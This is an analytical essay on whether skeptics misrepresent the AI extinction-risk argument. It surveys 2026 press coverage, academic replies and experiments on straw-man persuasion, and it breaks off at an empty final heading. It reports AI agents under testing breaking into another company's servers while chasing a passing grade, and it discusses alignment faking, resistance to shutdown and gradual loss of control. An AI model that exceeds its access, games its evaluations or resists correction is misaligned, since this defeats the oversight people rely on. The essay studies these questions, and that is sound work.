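Three articles rely on a straw man for a main point. The summary beneath Fair Observer's headline says we imagine AI rising against humanity because we attribute to it "human emotions and drives". It attributes this view only to "we", and its rebuttal fails because the AI risk argument doesn't assume that AI has emotions. *AI Apocalypse* (2026), a post on the blog A Plebe's Site, says that expecting an attack on civilization takes "extreme anthropomorphizing", because an advanced AI would have no reason to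 care about humanity "one way or the other". Proponents of the risk argument are worried because they expect this same indifference.

TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* says that AI can't decide to wipe out humanity because it "cannot decide anything as it lacks a mind." It gives Coxon the benefit of the doubt and calls the Hugging Face break-in extremely bad, though not because the agents had become sentient. But the AI risk argument doesn't assume that the agents were sentient or would need to be. If the article means that language models can't plan at all, that would be a real objection to premise 3, but the break-in is strong evidence that they can.

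The same blog post also makes the better argument that an AI that cut off our electricity would cut off its own, and that AI can't mine ore, refine metals or make the computers it runs on. A machine that needs human workers has a good reason to keep them alive and working. A proponent has to explain how that dependence would end, perhaps by saying that robots would take over the work or that the machine would wait. A critic can misdescribe an argument in one sentence and answer it properly in the next, which is a problem for any study that gives each article a single label.

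Skeptical articles often mention films, but their arguments seldom depend on them. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) suggests that people's opinions may depend on how deeply they "internalized" *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. That would be a straw man if it were the article's main argument. But its main objections, which don't depend on the joke, are that there is "no hard evidence" that language models will develop into anything superhuman, and that company leaders' warnings are full of marketing language. TechCentral.ie makes a similar joke about politicians who dimly remember science fiction films. Of the two articles outside the table, The Patriot Post's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2026) says in its summary that "we are not living in the plot of The Terminator". The headline of the other, Lind's *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026), is a complaint about public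 panic.

Skeptics most often object that the argument lacks evidence. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that Hubinger's 10 percent sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She misstates his estimate as a chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030", when he had said within a decade, but her objection applies just as well to 2036. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that journalists repeat such round numbers without asking how the catastrophe would happen, but accepts that AI acting on its own to build bioweapons or attack infrastructure would be a serious danger. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says that some of Coxon's claims are true and some are speculative. He also defends Coxon against people who lied about his career.

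Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes the complaint more precise with a formula from risk analysis:

*R* = *H* × *E* × *V*

Risk is the probability of a hazard, times the value of what is exposed to it, times how vulnerable that is. Benthall accepts that the exposure is enormous, since it could include every future human life, but he objects that the hazard is never specified beyond "AI". This is a reasonable complaint about social media posts. One person could reach 10 percent by giving a dangerous system a 20 percent chance of appearing and us a 50 percent chance of failing to stop it. Another could think the system has only a 10 percent chance of appearing but would certainly defeat us. They would agree on the number but disagree about whether better off switches are worth building. The complaint is weaker against the longer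 versions of the argument, because premises 1 to 3 describe the hazard and premise 4 describes the vulnerability.

Other writers focus on why the industry is issuing warnings. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, declines to guess what the executives believe. She argues that talk of extinction is convenient for them regardless, because it draws attention away from harms such as those of data centers. Her criticism neither misrepresents the AI risk argument nor addresses its premises.

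The summary of Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* refers to "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". But the article mentions Bostrom, Hawking, Yudkowsky and Soares, none of whom issued their warnings on behalf of an AI company. Ball may well be right that the industry has set the terms of the present debate. But the claim that the industry imposed the story has the same flaw as the claim that the story came from films, because others made the argument first.

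Two articles focus mainly on people. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more that some people will use AI to oppress and kill others. He reports Coxon's and Hubinger's statements accurately, although the picture above his article shows a robot staring at knives. The Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) argues that the systems behind recent hacking incidents are still under their handlers' control, but that the handlers have "taken their eyes off the ball." The second claim is very close to premise 4.

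The fairest summaries of the argument appear in two articles whose writers had asked a chatbot about it. Cyprus Mail (2026) prints ChatGPT's answer at length. The answer sets aside the "science-fiction version", in which AI wants to destroy us, and explains that a system could harm people simply because its objective left out their interests. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* includes the comparison with ants on a building site and says the danger is "just that we will be in the way". Its writer remains doubtful because he has lived through earlier predictions of doom, from nuclear war to climate change.

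The table gives the result for each article. A "yes" in the last column means the objection doesn't depend on a misstatement, though the objection may still be wrong.

| Article | Who holds the claim? | Did they? | Main objection | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Observer | "We" | No | Machines lack human drives | No |
| A Plebe's Site | "Insiders" | No | AI would not care about us | No, but its point about supplies does |
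| TechCentral.ie | Coxon, politicians | No | AI has no mind | Only if AI can't plan |
| Los Angeles Times | Coxon, Hubinger | Overstated | People are the danger | Partly |
| The American Conservative | "Doom-saying scientists" | Overstated | Earlier predictions failed | Partly |
| Shendruk | Hubinger | Wrong date | The 10 percent has no data | Yes |
| Salon | Company heads, "fearmongers" | Yes | No hard evidence | Yes |
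| Benthall | AI researchers | Yes | Nobody defines the hazard | Partly |
| Ball | The AI industry | Yes, but others did first | The industry set the terms | Partly |
| Franzen | Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei | Yes | Misuse is more worrying | Yes |
| Cyprus Mail | "AI experts" | Yes | Nobody explains the steps | Yes |
| Jones | Coxon, Hubinger | Yes | Hype without evidence | Yes |
| Lennard | Technology executives | Yes | Distraction | Yes |
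| Marcus | Coxon | Yes | Speculation | Yes |

The two articles marked "overstated" turn a possibility into a prediction. The Los Angeles Times denies that AI is "poised to extinguish humankind", and The American Conservative doubts that AI "will" wipe us out within a decade. Hubinger's estimate, if we take it as not much above 10 percent, implies that we will probably survive the decade, so he could agree with both. Proponents usually complain about four other straw men, which together are only slightly more common here than this distortion. A writer who says only that extinction is unlikely may wrongly believe he has contradicted Hubinger.

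Because the five added articles favored certain objections, the results need separating by source. Four of the five are in the table.

| Type of objection | Neutral searches (10 articles) | Added articles (4) | All (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A straw man as a main point | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Missing evidence or detail | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Distraction from present harms | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Industry motives | 2 | 3 | 5 |
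| At least one of the last three | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The impression holds up, though less strongly in the neutral searches, where six of ten articles use at least one of the three objections and three of ten rely on a straw man. Attacks on the industry's motives are noticeably rarer in those articles, but they may be more common on social media. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes "mostly left-leaning AI critics" responding that the companies are "just trying to scare us", but that is one writer's impression of a single day.

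None of the 14 articles suggests that we could simply unplug a dangerous AI. Briggs was still using that rebuttal in 2026, so it has not died out. If one skeptic in ten relied on it, a sample of 14 articles would still contain no examples nearly a quarter of the time. Three of the 14 articles contain straw men, which would be compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 51 percent even if the sample were random.

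The month's news also affected what these writers discussed. Most were responding to a resignation and a number, so they asked who was speaking and where the number came from. They might have said more about unplugging an AI or switching it off if the story had been about an AI that resisted being shut down.

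## When is the charge of straw man unfair?

Proponents sometimes wrongly accuse a skeptic of attacking a straw man. The skeptic may have answered the argument as proponents make it, or a version they have since revised. Some skeptics know the argument well and think one of its premises is false. Proponents also misdescribe skeptics, and the same three-part test applies when they do.

### Objections from a proponent

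One of the most thorough lists of objections to the AI risk argument comes from a proponent, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she divides the argument into three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be disastrous for us, and such systems would take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually gaining power. She looks for gaps in each claim. She still considers the risk "a reasonable concern", but she doesn't see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

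Grace begins with the word "goal-directed". Omohundro's reasoning applies to an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score. That calculation is too large for any physical machine, so real machines only approximate it. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for a new way to do it. She thinks companies might prefer machines like this, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the firm's success in unforeseen ways.

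Omohundro expected a machine to repair its own inconsistencies until it had a single clear goal. Grace replies that the repairs might not lead there. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices an inconsistency between oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. But it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular.

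Her second group of objections concerns values. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile because leaving out a single one, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace answers that a human face is fragile in the same way, since it looks wrong without a nose, yet image generators hardly ever leave out the nose. A person listing human values from memory might omit one, but a system trained on many examples is more likely to get them all slightly wrong. This matters for the comparison with dialing nine digits of a phone number correctly because, if Grace is right, errors in training are more like giving safety half its proper weight than leaving it out.

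Grace herself gives the main reply, which is that a system might understand that it is in training and pretend to have the intended values, in which case its real values could be anything. The emergent misalignment experiments also show that training can change a model's behavior in areas far from the training data, although the researchers used deliberately bad examples.

Grace also doubts that a machine somewhat smarter than a person would quickly overpower humanity. A genius in the Stone Age struggled to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean, because people inherit what earlier generations worked out. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. A proponent can reply that a company may run a great many copies of one AI. Grace concedes that AI systems would probably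 be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

Grace's last objection is that the argument proves too much. Corporations pursue goals, have abilities no individual has, and seek power, and their goals don't match everyone else's, so by the same reasoning they should have destroyed us. Grace anticipates the reply that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or talk to the press. She says that if this is what makes corporations safe, the argument about AI should include it. This is a reasonable demand, and proponents can meet it by pointing out that an AI system could run without human staff.

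Grace describes how the world might look if each objection holds, so we can check some of them. In one sketch, most customers want systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which turn an input into an output without trying to change the world. That sketch has held up poorly, since companies now sell agents, and in July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents found their own way into another company's servers. But those agents pursued a passing grade in a disorganized way, which fits her description of half-formed agents quite well.

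### "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay called "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the thesis as a claim that a long causal chain separates a new AI capability from its effects on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. This gives people many chances to intervene. Laws, institutions and habits impose many of the limits on what AI can do, and a machine can't remove those limits by redesigning itself.

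The essay distinguishes capability from power. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes its prediction that control will stay mainly with people and organizations, and that more and more jobs will consist of working with AI and controlling it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That contradicts premise 4, that people may fail to notice or correct a problem in time. It also makes premise 2 matter much less, because a misaligned system would do limited harm if people could reliably contain it.

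*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) is one of the main replies to the essay's claim that AI belongs with electricity, the car and the internet. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson agrees that AI will change the job market slowly, but he thinks its dangers are abnormal because new abilities surprise even the developers. He concludes that governments may need to stop companies from selling some products.

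Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in May 2026 in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after their essay. They concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow-moving organizations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether new tools help attackers or defenders more. Programs that find security flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders came to rely on them. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend money on protecting hospitals, schools and power grids than try to keep capable models out of circulation, which they think would gain a few months at most. This is a serious answer, but they write almost entirely about misuse and say little about a system that pursues its own aims.

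The Hugging Face break-in tests the thesis more directly. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, calls it a turning point and notes that the models were undergoing internal testing. The harm therefore came during development, which matters less according to the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents software tools and a route to the internet amounts to deploying them. They could also argue that control is feasible, citing Heidy Khlaaf, who thinks basic engineering would have prevented the incident. But even feasible controls don't prevent harm if a leading company doesn't use them.

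Two months earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan had acknowledged "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. This doesn't contradict the essay, which assumed that capabilities would keep improving. In the 2025 guide they say that neither a disappointing model nor a sudden breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the essay's thesis. That makes the thesis hard to test, although they accept that it is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. Critics can reasonably complain about this, but it would be unfair to say that the essay attacks a straw man.

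### Distraction

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and colleagues evaluate three objections from the popular debate and conclude that none gives a compelling reason to pay less attention to the risk. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about that risk, but they set out each argument in numbered premises, so readers can judge the reasoning for themselves.

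The first objection is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply from 2024, quotes a *Nature* editorial that described such talk as "fearmongering" and called for discussion of "actual risks" instead. The strongest form of the objection adds that AI companies have a motive to encourage this talk. An Undark essay points out that a company gives up far less by warning of a hypothetical danger than by fixing a present one. A Lawfare article about the July break-in uses the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to advertise them. The article suggests only that OpenAI presented the break-in in the most flattering way, not that the company staged it.

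This objection is about the effects of making the AI risk argument in public. It doesn't describe the argument, so it can't be a straw man of it, and it could be correct even if all four of the argument's premises were true.

Swoboda and colleagues reply by asking whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it takes attention from present harms. For example, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of extinction. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the objection predicts. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible, since a regulator who worries about biased data and one who worries about extinction may want different rules.

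*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated several possible effects of AI.

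The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing one, on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted probability |
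|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely they are | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely they are | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How serious they would be | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How serious they would be | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

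Six of the seven effects are increases, most of them too small to distinguish from chance. The one decrease is the largest effect in the table and falls just short of the usual standard for significance, but it didn't recur in the third study. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a proponent's essay, treats this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines. Critics who make the distraction argument are often worried about legislators' time, research money and access to ministers, which can run short even when the public can worry about two things at once.

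### Human frailty and checkpoints

The second objection that Swoboda and colleagues examine is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, greed or believing the hype. On this view, we already have good reasons to correct those failings, so we needn't devote many resources to scenarios about superintelligence. Khlaaf's diagnosis of the July break-in is an argument of this kind. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people can correct the failings and also study extreme scenarios, and may need to study the scenarios to find out which failings matter most. They add that the objection becomes true but empty if its defender counts every possible accident as a human failing.

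The third objection is that a superintelligence could destroy us only after a series of steps, and people could stop it at any of them. We would have to build it, supply it with power and chips, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons, and then fail to switch it off. Pinker argues that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Eric Schmidt suggested in 2016 that people would notice such a machine and turn it off.

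This argument is much stronger if the checkpoints fail independently. Suppose there are five checkpoints and people have an 80 percent chance of stopping the machine at each. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is about 1 in 3,000. But if all five would fail for the same reason, for example because nobody recognizes the danger, the chance is 1 in 5. OpenAI missed warnings before the July break-in, and those failures partly shared a cause.

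Swoboda and colleagues dismiss the later checkpoints because a superintelligence, by definition, would be far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. But being better at hacking than any person doesn't guarantee a way into every weapons system, and a superintelligence might still depend on human workers. Their argument about the first checkpoint is more convincing. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and no leading company joined it. OpenAI did halt work on the model behind the July break-in, but only after the harm was done.

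### When the argument has changed

Older versions of the argument usually involved a machine whose designers had written down its goal. It would redesign itself, quickly become vastly more intelligent, and resist any attempt to change the goal. More recent versions are often about systems that acquire their aims in training and people losing control in stages.

| | Older versions | Many recent versions |
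|---|---|---|
| Source of the goal | Designers specify it badly | Training produces something nobody intended |
| Speed | Sudden, after rapid self-improvement | Sudden or gradual |
| Number of systems | Usually one | Often many |
| Early signs | Few, because the machine hides its aims | Smaller incidents that people can study |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three recent incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of a scale for loss of control. A graded scale is useful only if control can be lost by degrees, so its use here shows how far the emphasis has moved from sudden, total loss.

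Skeptics deserve some credit for the change. Grace suspects that in 2009, when writing values down by hand seemed closer to the plan, proponents concluded that values are fragile, and that they never revised this conclusion for systems that learn from examples. She also says that the case for a sudden takeover needs evidence about speed, because feedback loops can run at any rate. If each redesign improves a machine half as much as the one before, even an endless series adds up to only twice the first improvement. If each redesign instead makes the machine 10 percent more capable, its ability doubles about every seven redesigns, but each one could take a day or a year.

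A critic who attacks the older version is therefore not necessarily misrepresenting anyone. When Pinker objected in 2019 to machines with a single badly chosen goal, Russell had just published a book about badly chosen objectives. Proponents have not abandoned the older version either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) still summarizes the case with a misspecified goal and an "intelligence explosion". According to Narayanan and Kapoor, self-improvement is one of the main points of disagreement for Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*.

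The critic goes wrong by claiming to have refuted more than the version under attack. Someone who shows in 2026 that self-improvement will be slow rules out the sudden takeover but not the gradual one, and would be attacking a weak man if they claimed to have refuted the whole argument. Proponents likewise should not answer an old objection by switching to the newer version and implying that they meant it all along, which Aikin and Casey call an iron man.

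The two versions still share the four premises, so an objection to premise 4 applies to both. One example is LeCun's claim that engineers would always keep a way to correct a machine. A critic who makes such an objection doesn't need to say which version it is aimed at.

### Does LeCun know better?

The journalist Tom Chivers has publicly complained that LeCun keeps answering claims nobody in AI safety makes. Some proponents suspect LeCun does this on purpose.

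LeCun restated the argument accurately in the 2019 debate, so ignorance of it can't explain why he told a reporter in 2023 that the idea of an AI takeover was a projection of human nature.

Readers who discussed Chivers's complaint suggested more charitable explanations. One thought LeCun might be speaking to the general public, many of whom do expect machines to have human motives, and might consider that belief more urgent to address than anything safety researchers say. If so, he is answering a view people actually hold. Another reader objected that he should at least mention that better arguments exist. A third said LeCun might not mention them because he doesn't think they are better. This reader added that he seems sincere in longer conversations, such as one with the computer scientist Andrew Ng about the proposed pause.

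All of these explanations fit LeCun's published words. Nobody has produced evidence of what he intended, but the three-part test doesn't require it. When he tells a general audience that machines won't crave power, he is fairly answering the people who believe they will. The same remark is a straw man when he offers it as an answer to Yudkowsky or Russell, even if he doesn't intend it as one. His replies in the 2019 debate addressed Russell's real claim, and a proponent who calls them straw men is avoiding the disagreement.

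Newspaper quotations are especially weak evidence of intent, because reporters shorten what people tell them. LeCun may have given the rest of his reasoning in 2023 and had it cut, as happened to parts of Musk's and Hawking's.

In 2026, the reader who defended LeCun added a note saying that models trained on most of the internet had turned out to be more human-like than safety researchers expected, so the naive view looked better than it once had. He expects the influence of this training data to fade but admits he has no hard evidence.

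### Armstrong's list of myths

Proponents have often published lists of myths about AI risk. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote one in the mid-2010s after some misleading articles quoted him. Richard Loosemore, a skeptic who had published a paper on AI motivation, graded each of its eleven entries, calling one accurate, one partly true and five straw men. The table compares those five with what people have said since.

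| Supposed myth | Has anyone said it? |
|---|---|
| Humanity will survive because it always has | The American Conservative's writer came close in 2026 |
| Uncertainty about AI means we are safe | Not quite, but 42 percent of Field's experts think advanced AI too distant to worry about |
| The danger involves Terminator robots | Mostly pictures and headlines |
| More intelligent machines will be more moral | Melanie Mitchell came close in 2024 |
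| AI has to be evil to be dangerous | Shermer, and LeCun in his 2016 post |

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* that she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values, such as that killing everyone is wrong. Swoboda and colleagues quote the interview. Loosemore had said that few people, if any, think intelligence alone guarantees morality. Mitchell didn't claim a guarantee either, but her view is close enough to Armstrong's entry to give it a real target, and the last entry has a clear one.

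Loosemore's charge therefore fails for at least two of the five, but he had a good reason to complain. Armstrong didn't attribute the myths to anyone, so readers couldn't check whether he was being fair. Several entries also aren't myths about the AI risk argument. Someone who thinks humanity will survive because it always has may understand the argument and still reject it for a bad reason.

Loosemore had a stronger case against the first entry, which denied that proponents are certain of doom. Armstrong wrote that "we" claim only that the danger is too likely to ignore. Loosemore quoted Omohundro, who had written that, without special precautions, an advanced AI "will resist being turned off". Omohundro was predicting what happens if people do nothing, but "will" is still stronger than Armstrong's summary, and Yudkowsky and Soares have since made much stronger claims. Speaking for all proponents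 in such mild terms makes their critics look careless.

Another entry denied that proponents expect AI to be too stupid to understand its instructions. Armstrong answered that a powerful AI would know what we meant but might not care. Loosemore had argued in his paper that only a trivially bad design would behave like that, and he complained that researchers kept repeating the claim without addressing his analysis. By his account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute declined an invitation to respond when he presented the paper. Loosemore had read the argument and rejected one of its premises, so a list of popular myths does not answer him, whether or not his analysis is right.

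### Explaining disagreement by ignorance

Armstrong's list assumes that people who reject the argument have probably misunderstood it, and Yampolskiy and Field also attribute much skepticism to ignorance. Others explain it psychologically. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The writer admits to sharing that wish but also gives reasons to reject the essay, which are the only part of the reply that counts against it.

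Some proponents are ruder. Lawfare quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz addressing people who thought the July break-in was a marketing stunt as "you morons". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* has a title that uses a word usually applied to the rejection of settled science, but the probability of an AI catastrophe is not settled. Skeptics are rude too when they call the argument childish or say that its supporters have watched too many films.

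Narayanan and Kapoor offer a better explanation for why informed opponents can look foolish to each other. They had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that there is no reason to think evolution on the African savanna brought human forecasting anywhere near its limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor think human abilities come from tools, including AI, rather than biology, so to them his reply missed the point. They suggest that anyone who takes a single claim out of its framework will find the other side "clueless".

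They then ask whether Alexander believes they think a time traveler from the savanna could predict elections. He hadn't suggested anything so silly, and he had recognized that human performance isn't fixed. Both sides had read the same paragraph closely and were writing in good faith, but they still misstated each other.

Ignorance does not explain the best-known disagreement in the field either. Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun both helped invent deep learning and have heard the case for and against many times. Hinton left Google so he could speak freely about the danger, while LeCun calls the danger preposterous. Swoboda and colleagues point out that when leading experts differ this much, at least one group must be badly wrong.

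## Does misstating the argument persuade people?

Misstating an opponent's argument doesn't seem to persuade many people who are paying attention. In experiments on other subjects, it usually made the speaker look worse without clearly changing what the audience believed. It worked better on people with little reason to care about the subject, so it may also work better on the many people who encounter the AI risk argument only in passing.

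### Trust and persuasion

The most careful evidence comes from Younis (2026), *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, in the journal *Argumentation*. Younis registered predictions in advance and ran three experiments with 200 people each. Participants read six short exchanges about which of two charities to support. In one, the choice was between a charity with low overheads and one with higher overheads that did more good for the money.

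Speaker A gave two arguments for one of two charities. Speaker B then argued for the other, after restating A's position faithfully, distorting it, or not restating it at all. B's own argument was the same in all three versions. In a separate test, 81 people rated how accurately B had represented A. The distorted restatements averaged 2.54 out of 7 and the faithful ones 4.88, so readers could tell them apart, but they rated even the faithful ones only moderately accurate.

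Each experiment measured a different reaction to B. The table shows how misrepresenting A changed the average score on a seven-point scale.

| Reaction to speaker B | Compared with no restatement | Compared with an accurate one |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | −0.35 | −0.39 |
| Reasonableness | −0.67 | −0.74 |
| Agreement and persuasiveness | +0.03 | −0.15 |
| Willingness to choose B's charity | +0.12 | 0.00 |

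Only the differences in the top two rows are statistically significant. Younis had expected misrepresentation to make B less persuasive as well, but found no sign that it did. This is probably because readers judged B's conduct separately from B's case for the charity, which was equally good in every version.

The experiment can't rule out a small effect on persuasion. Given the margin of error, misrepresenting A could have moved the choice of charity from about 0.15 points against B to 0.4 points in B's favor, compared with not restating A at all.

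Younis's speakers also restated A's arguments without trying to refute them directly, so they made only half of a straw man as Oswald and Lewiński define it. A columnist who writes that proponents expect evil robots, and then explains why a robot can't be evil, gives readers a reason to reject the distorted claim, which might persuade them more than the distortion alone.

### Inattentive audiences

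Bizer, Kozak and Holterman had tested a political version in 2009. As Younis describes it, participants read statements by two fictitious candidates and said which they preferred. One candidate's statement either did or did not include a straw man. The researchers told some participants that the election was in their own state and others that it was in a distant one.

Bizer and colleagues found that the straw man made no difference across participants as a whole. It helped the candidate who used it when the election was far from where participants lived, but not when it was nearby. It also worked better on people with a high need for structure, who like to make up their minds quickly. They concluded that a straw man is more persuasive when people aren't inclined to think carefully about what they read.

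An average of zero can therefore hide effects in opposite directions. Suppose that a straw man raises agreement by 0.3 points among readers who miss it and lowers agreement by 0.5 points among those who notice. If *n* is the share who notice, the average change is

(1 − *n*) × 0.3 − *n* × 0.5

With these made-up numbers, the effects cancel out when 37.5 percent of readers notice. If only 10 percent do, average agreement rises by 0.22 points. Younis didn't ask participants in the main experiments whether they had noticed the distortion, because the question might have made them read differently. So those experiments can't show whether effects like these offset each other.

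### Distortions that are harder to notice

Wording affects how readily people accept a straw man. Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019) tested this in *What makes a straw man acceptable?*, which reports three experiments in French. To measure acceptability, they asked participants whether a reply was coherent and proportionate, and whether they agreed with the person who gave it. They treated a low score as a sign that participants had sensed the distortion, though a reply might also score low just because it was rude.

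People accepted a straw man more readily when it distorted a supporting argument than when it distorted the opponent's overall position. They accepted it less readily when the speaker linked the distorted claim to the reply with the French word *puisque* (roughly "since") than when the speaker used no connecting word, perhaps because *puisque* signals that the claim is someone else's and prompts people to check it. English connectives may not have the same effect.

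The remaining experiment compared distortions that stayed close to the original words with looser ones. If the speaker said that having a child brings a lot of financial costs, a close distortion was that having a child means financial ruin, and a looser one was that it's only about the money. People accepted the close version more readily, possibly because they read the familiar words less carefully.

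Schumann and colleagues also found that people agreed less with a speaker who used a straw man than with one who gave a comparable fair reply. Younis found no such drop in agreement, but in that study speaker B always gave a separate argument for the other charity, which readers could agree with whatever they thought of the restatement.

People notice an attack more easily than a distortion. *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?* (Schumann, 2022) reports two later experiments in which participants easily recognized that a person using a straw man disagreed with the opponent. Likewise, someone who reads that AI won't turn evil can see that the writer disagrees with somebody, but not whether anyone holds the view being rejected.

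### Prior belief

People's politics mattered much more than fairness in an experiment by Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*. Twenty left-leaning people with a strong interest in politics saw 30 political exchanges. In 20 of the exchanges, the reply was a straw man that changed the scope of the original claim. For example, one speaker says we should do more for refugees fleeing war, and the other answers that we can't let "anyone and everyone" in without checks.

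Participants first answered questions from memory about what the speakers had said. They then rated the quality of each argument from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore their own opinions, and explained their ratings in an interview. These are the average ratings of the replies:

| Reply | Straw man | Not a straw man |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 6.01 | 7.09 |
| Right-wing | 2.50 | 3.12 |

Straw men scored 0.85 points lower on average than fairer replies, while left-wing replies scored 3.66 points higher than right-wing ones. A straw man from the participants' own side scored nearly twice as high as a fairer reply from the other side. Participants marked down their own side's straw men slightly more than the other side's, so they weren't simply excusing their allies.

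The interviews are more worrying, because participants identified fewer than half of the straw men even though they had already seen each exchange twice and had both arguments in front of them. They were no better at identifying the other side's straw men than their own side's. The true detection rate may be somewhat higher, because the interviewer asked only why they had given each rating, and some may have noticed a distortion without mentioning it.

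The sample was very small, and the fairer replies came from different exchanges, so the 0.85-point gap could partly reflect other differences between the exchanges. At least one of the fairer replies was not very fair either, since it told a supporter of abortion rights not to "use the gender card to justify murder". Younis's comparison is cleaner because only the restatement changed.

Seremeta and colleagues conclude that straw men did not distort people's memory of the original argument. But participants answered less accurately when a question used the distorted wording. That might be because it's harder to reject a false statement than to recognize a true one, or because some participants had begun to remember the distorted version. The experiment can't easily separate these explanations. The difference matters because a straw man can give people a false idea of what someone believes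 without persuading them of anything else.

### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is how closely the audience was following. In the standard experiment on this, *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman gave undergraduates a message that went against their views. They varied the strength of its arguments, the expertise of its source and how much the issue affected the students personally. Macmillan's *Effect of persuasive arguments on attitude under various experimental conditions*, a textbook graph of the data, shows that strong arguments mattered more than an expert source when the issue affected the students, and less when it didn't. Bizer's distant election fits this pattern, since people with no stake in the outcome had little reason to check whether a candidate was being fair.

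Whether the audience knows the original argument also matters. Younis's participants had just read speaker A's own words when they judged B's version of them, but newspaper readers often have only the critic's version. Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2018) write in *What makes a Straw Man efficient?* that a straw man succeeds when the audience can't detect it. Readers who haven't seen the original argument can hardly detect a distortion of it, so these experiments may underestimate how well straw men work in print.

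The exchanges in Younis's and Seremeta's experiments also ended before the misrepresented speaker could answer. An answer might expose the distortion and further reduce trust in the critic. But Schumann, drawing on the linguist Louis de Saussure, explains that answering puts the target on the defensive. The target has to explain what the critic got wrong, and so has less time to argue for the original position. Proponents who publish lists of myths about AI are using their time this way. Sometimes answering is still worthwhile. When a commenter told LeCun in 2019 that his essay had missed the point, LeCun made some of his best objections in the thread that followed.

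### How far this applies to AI

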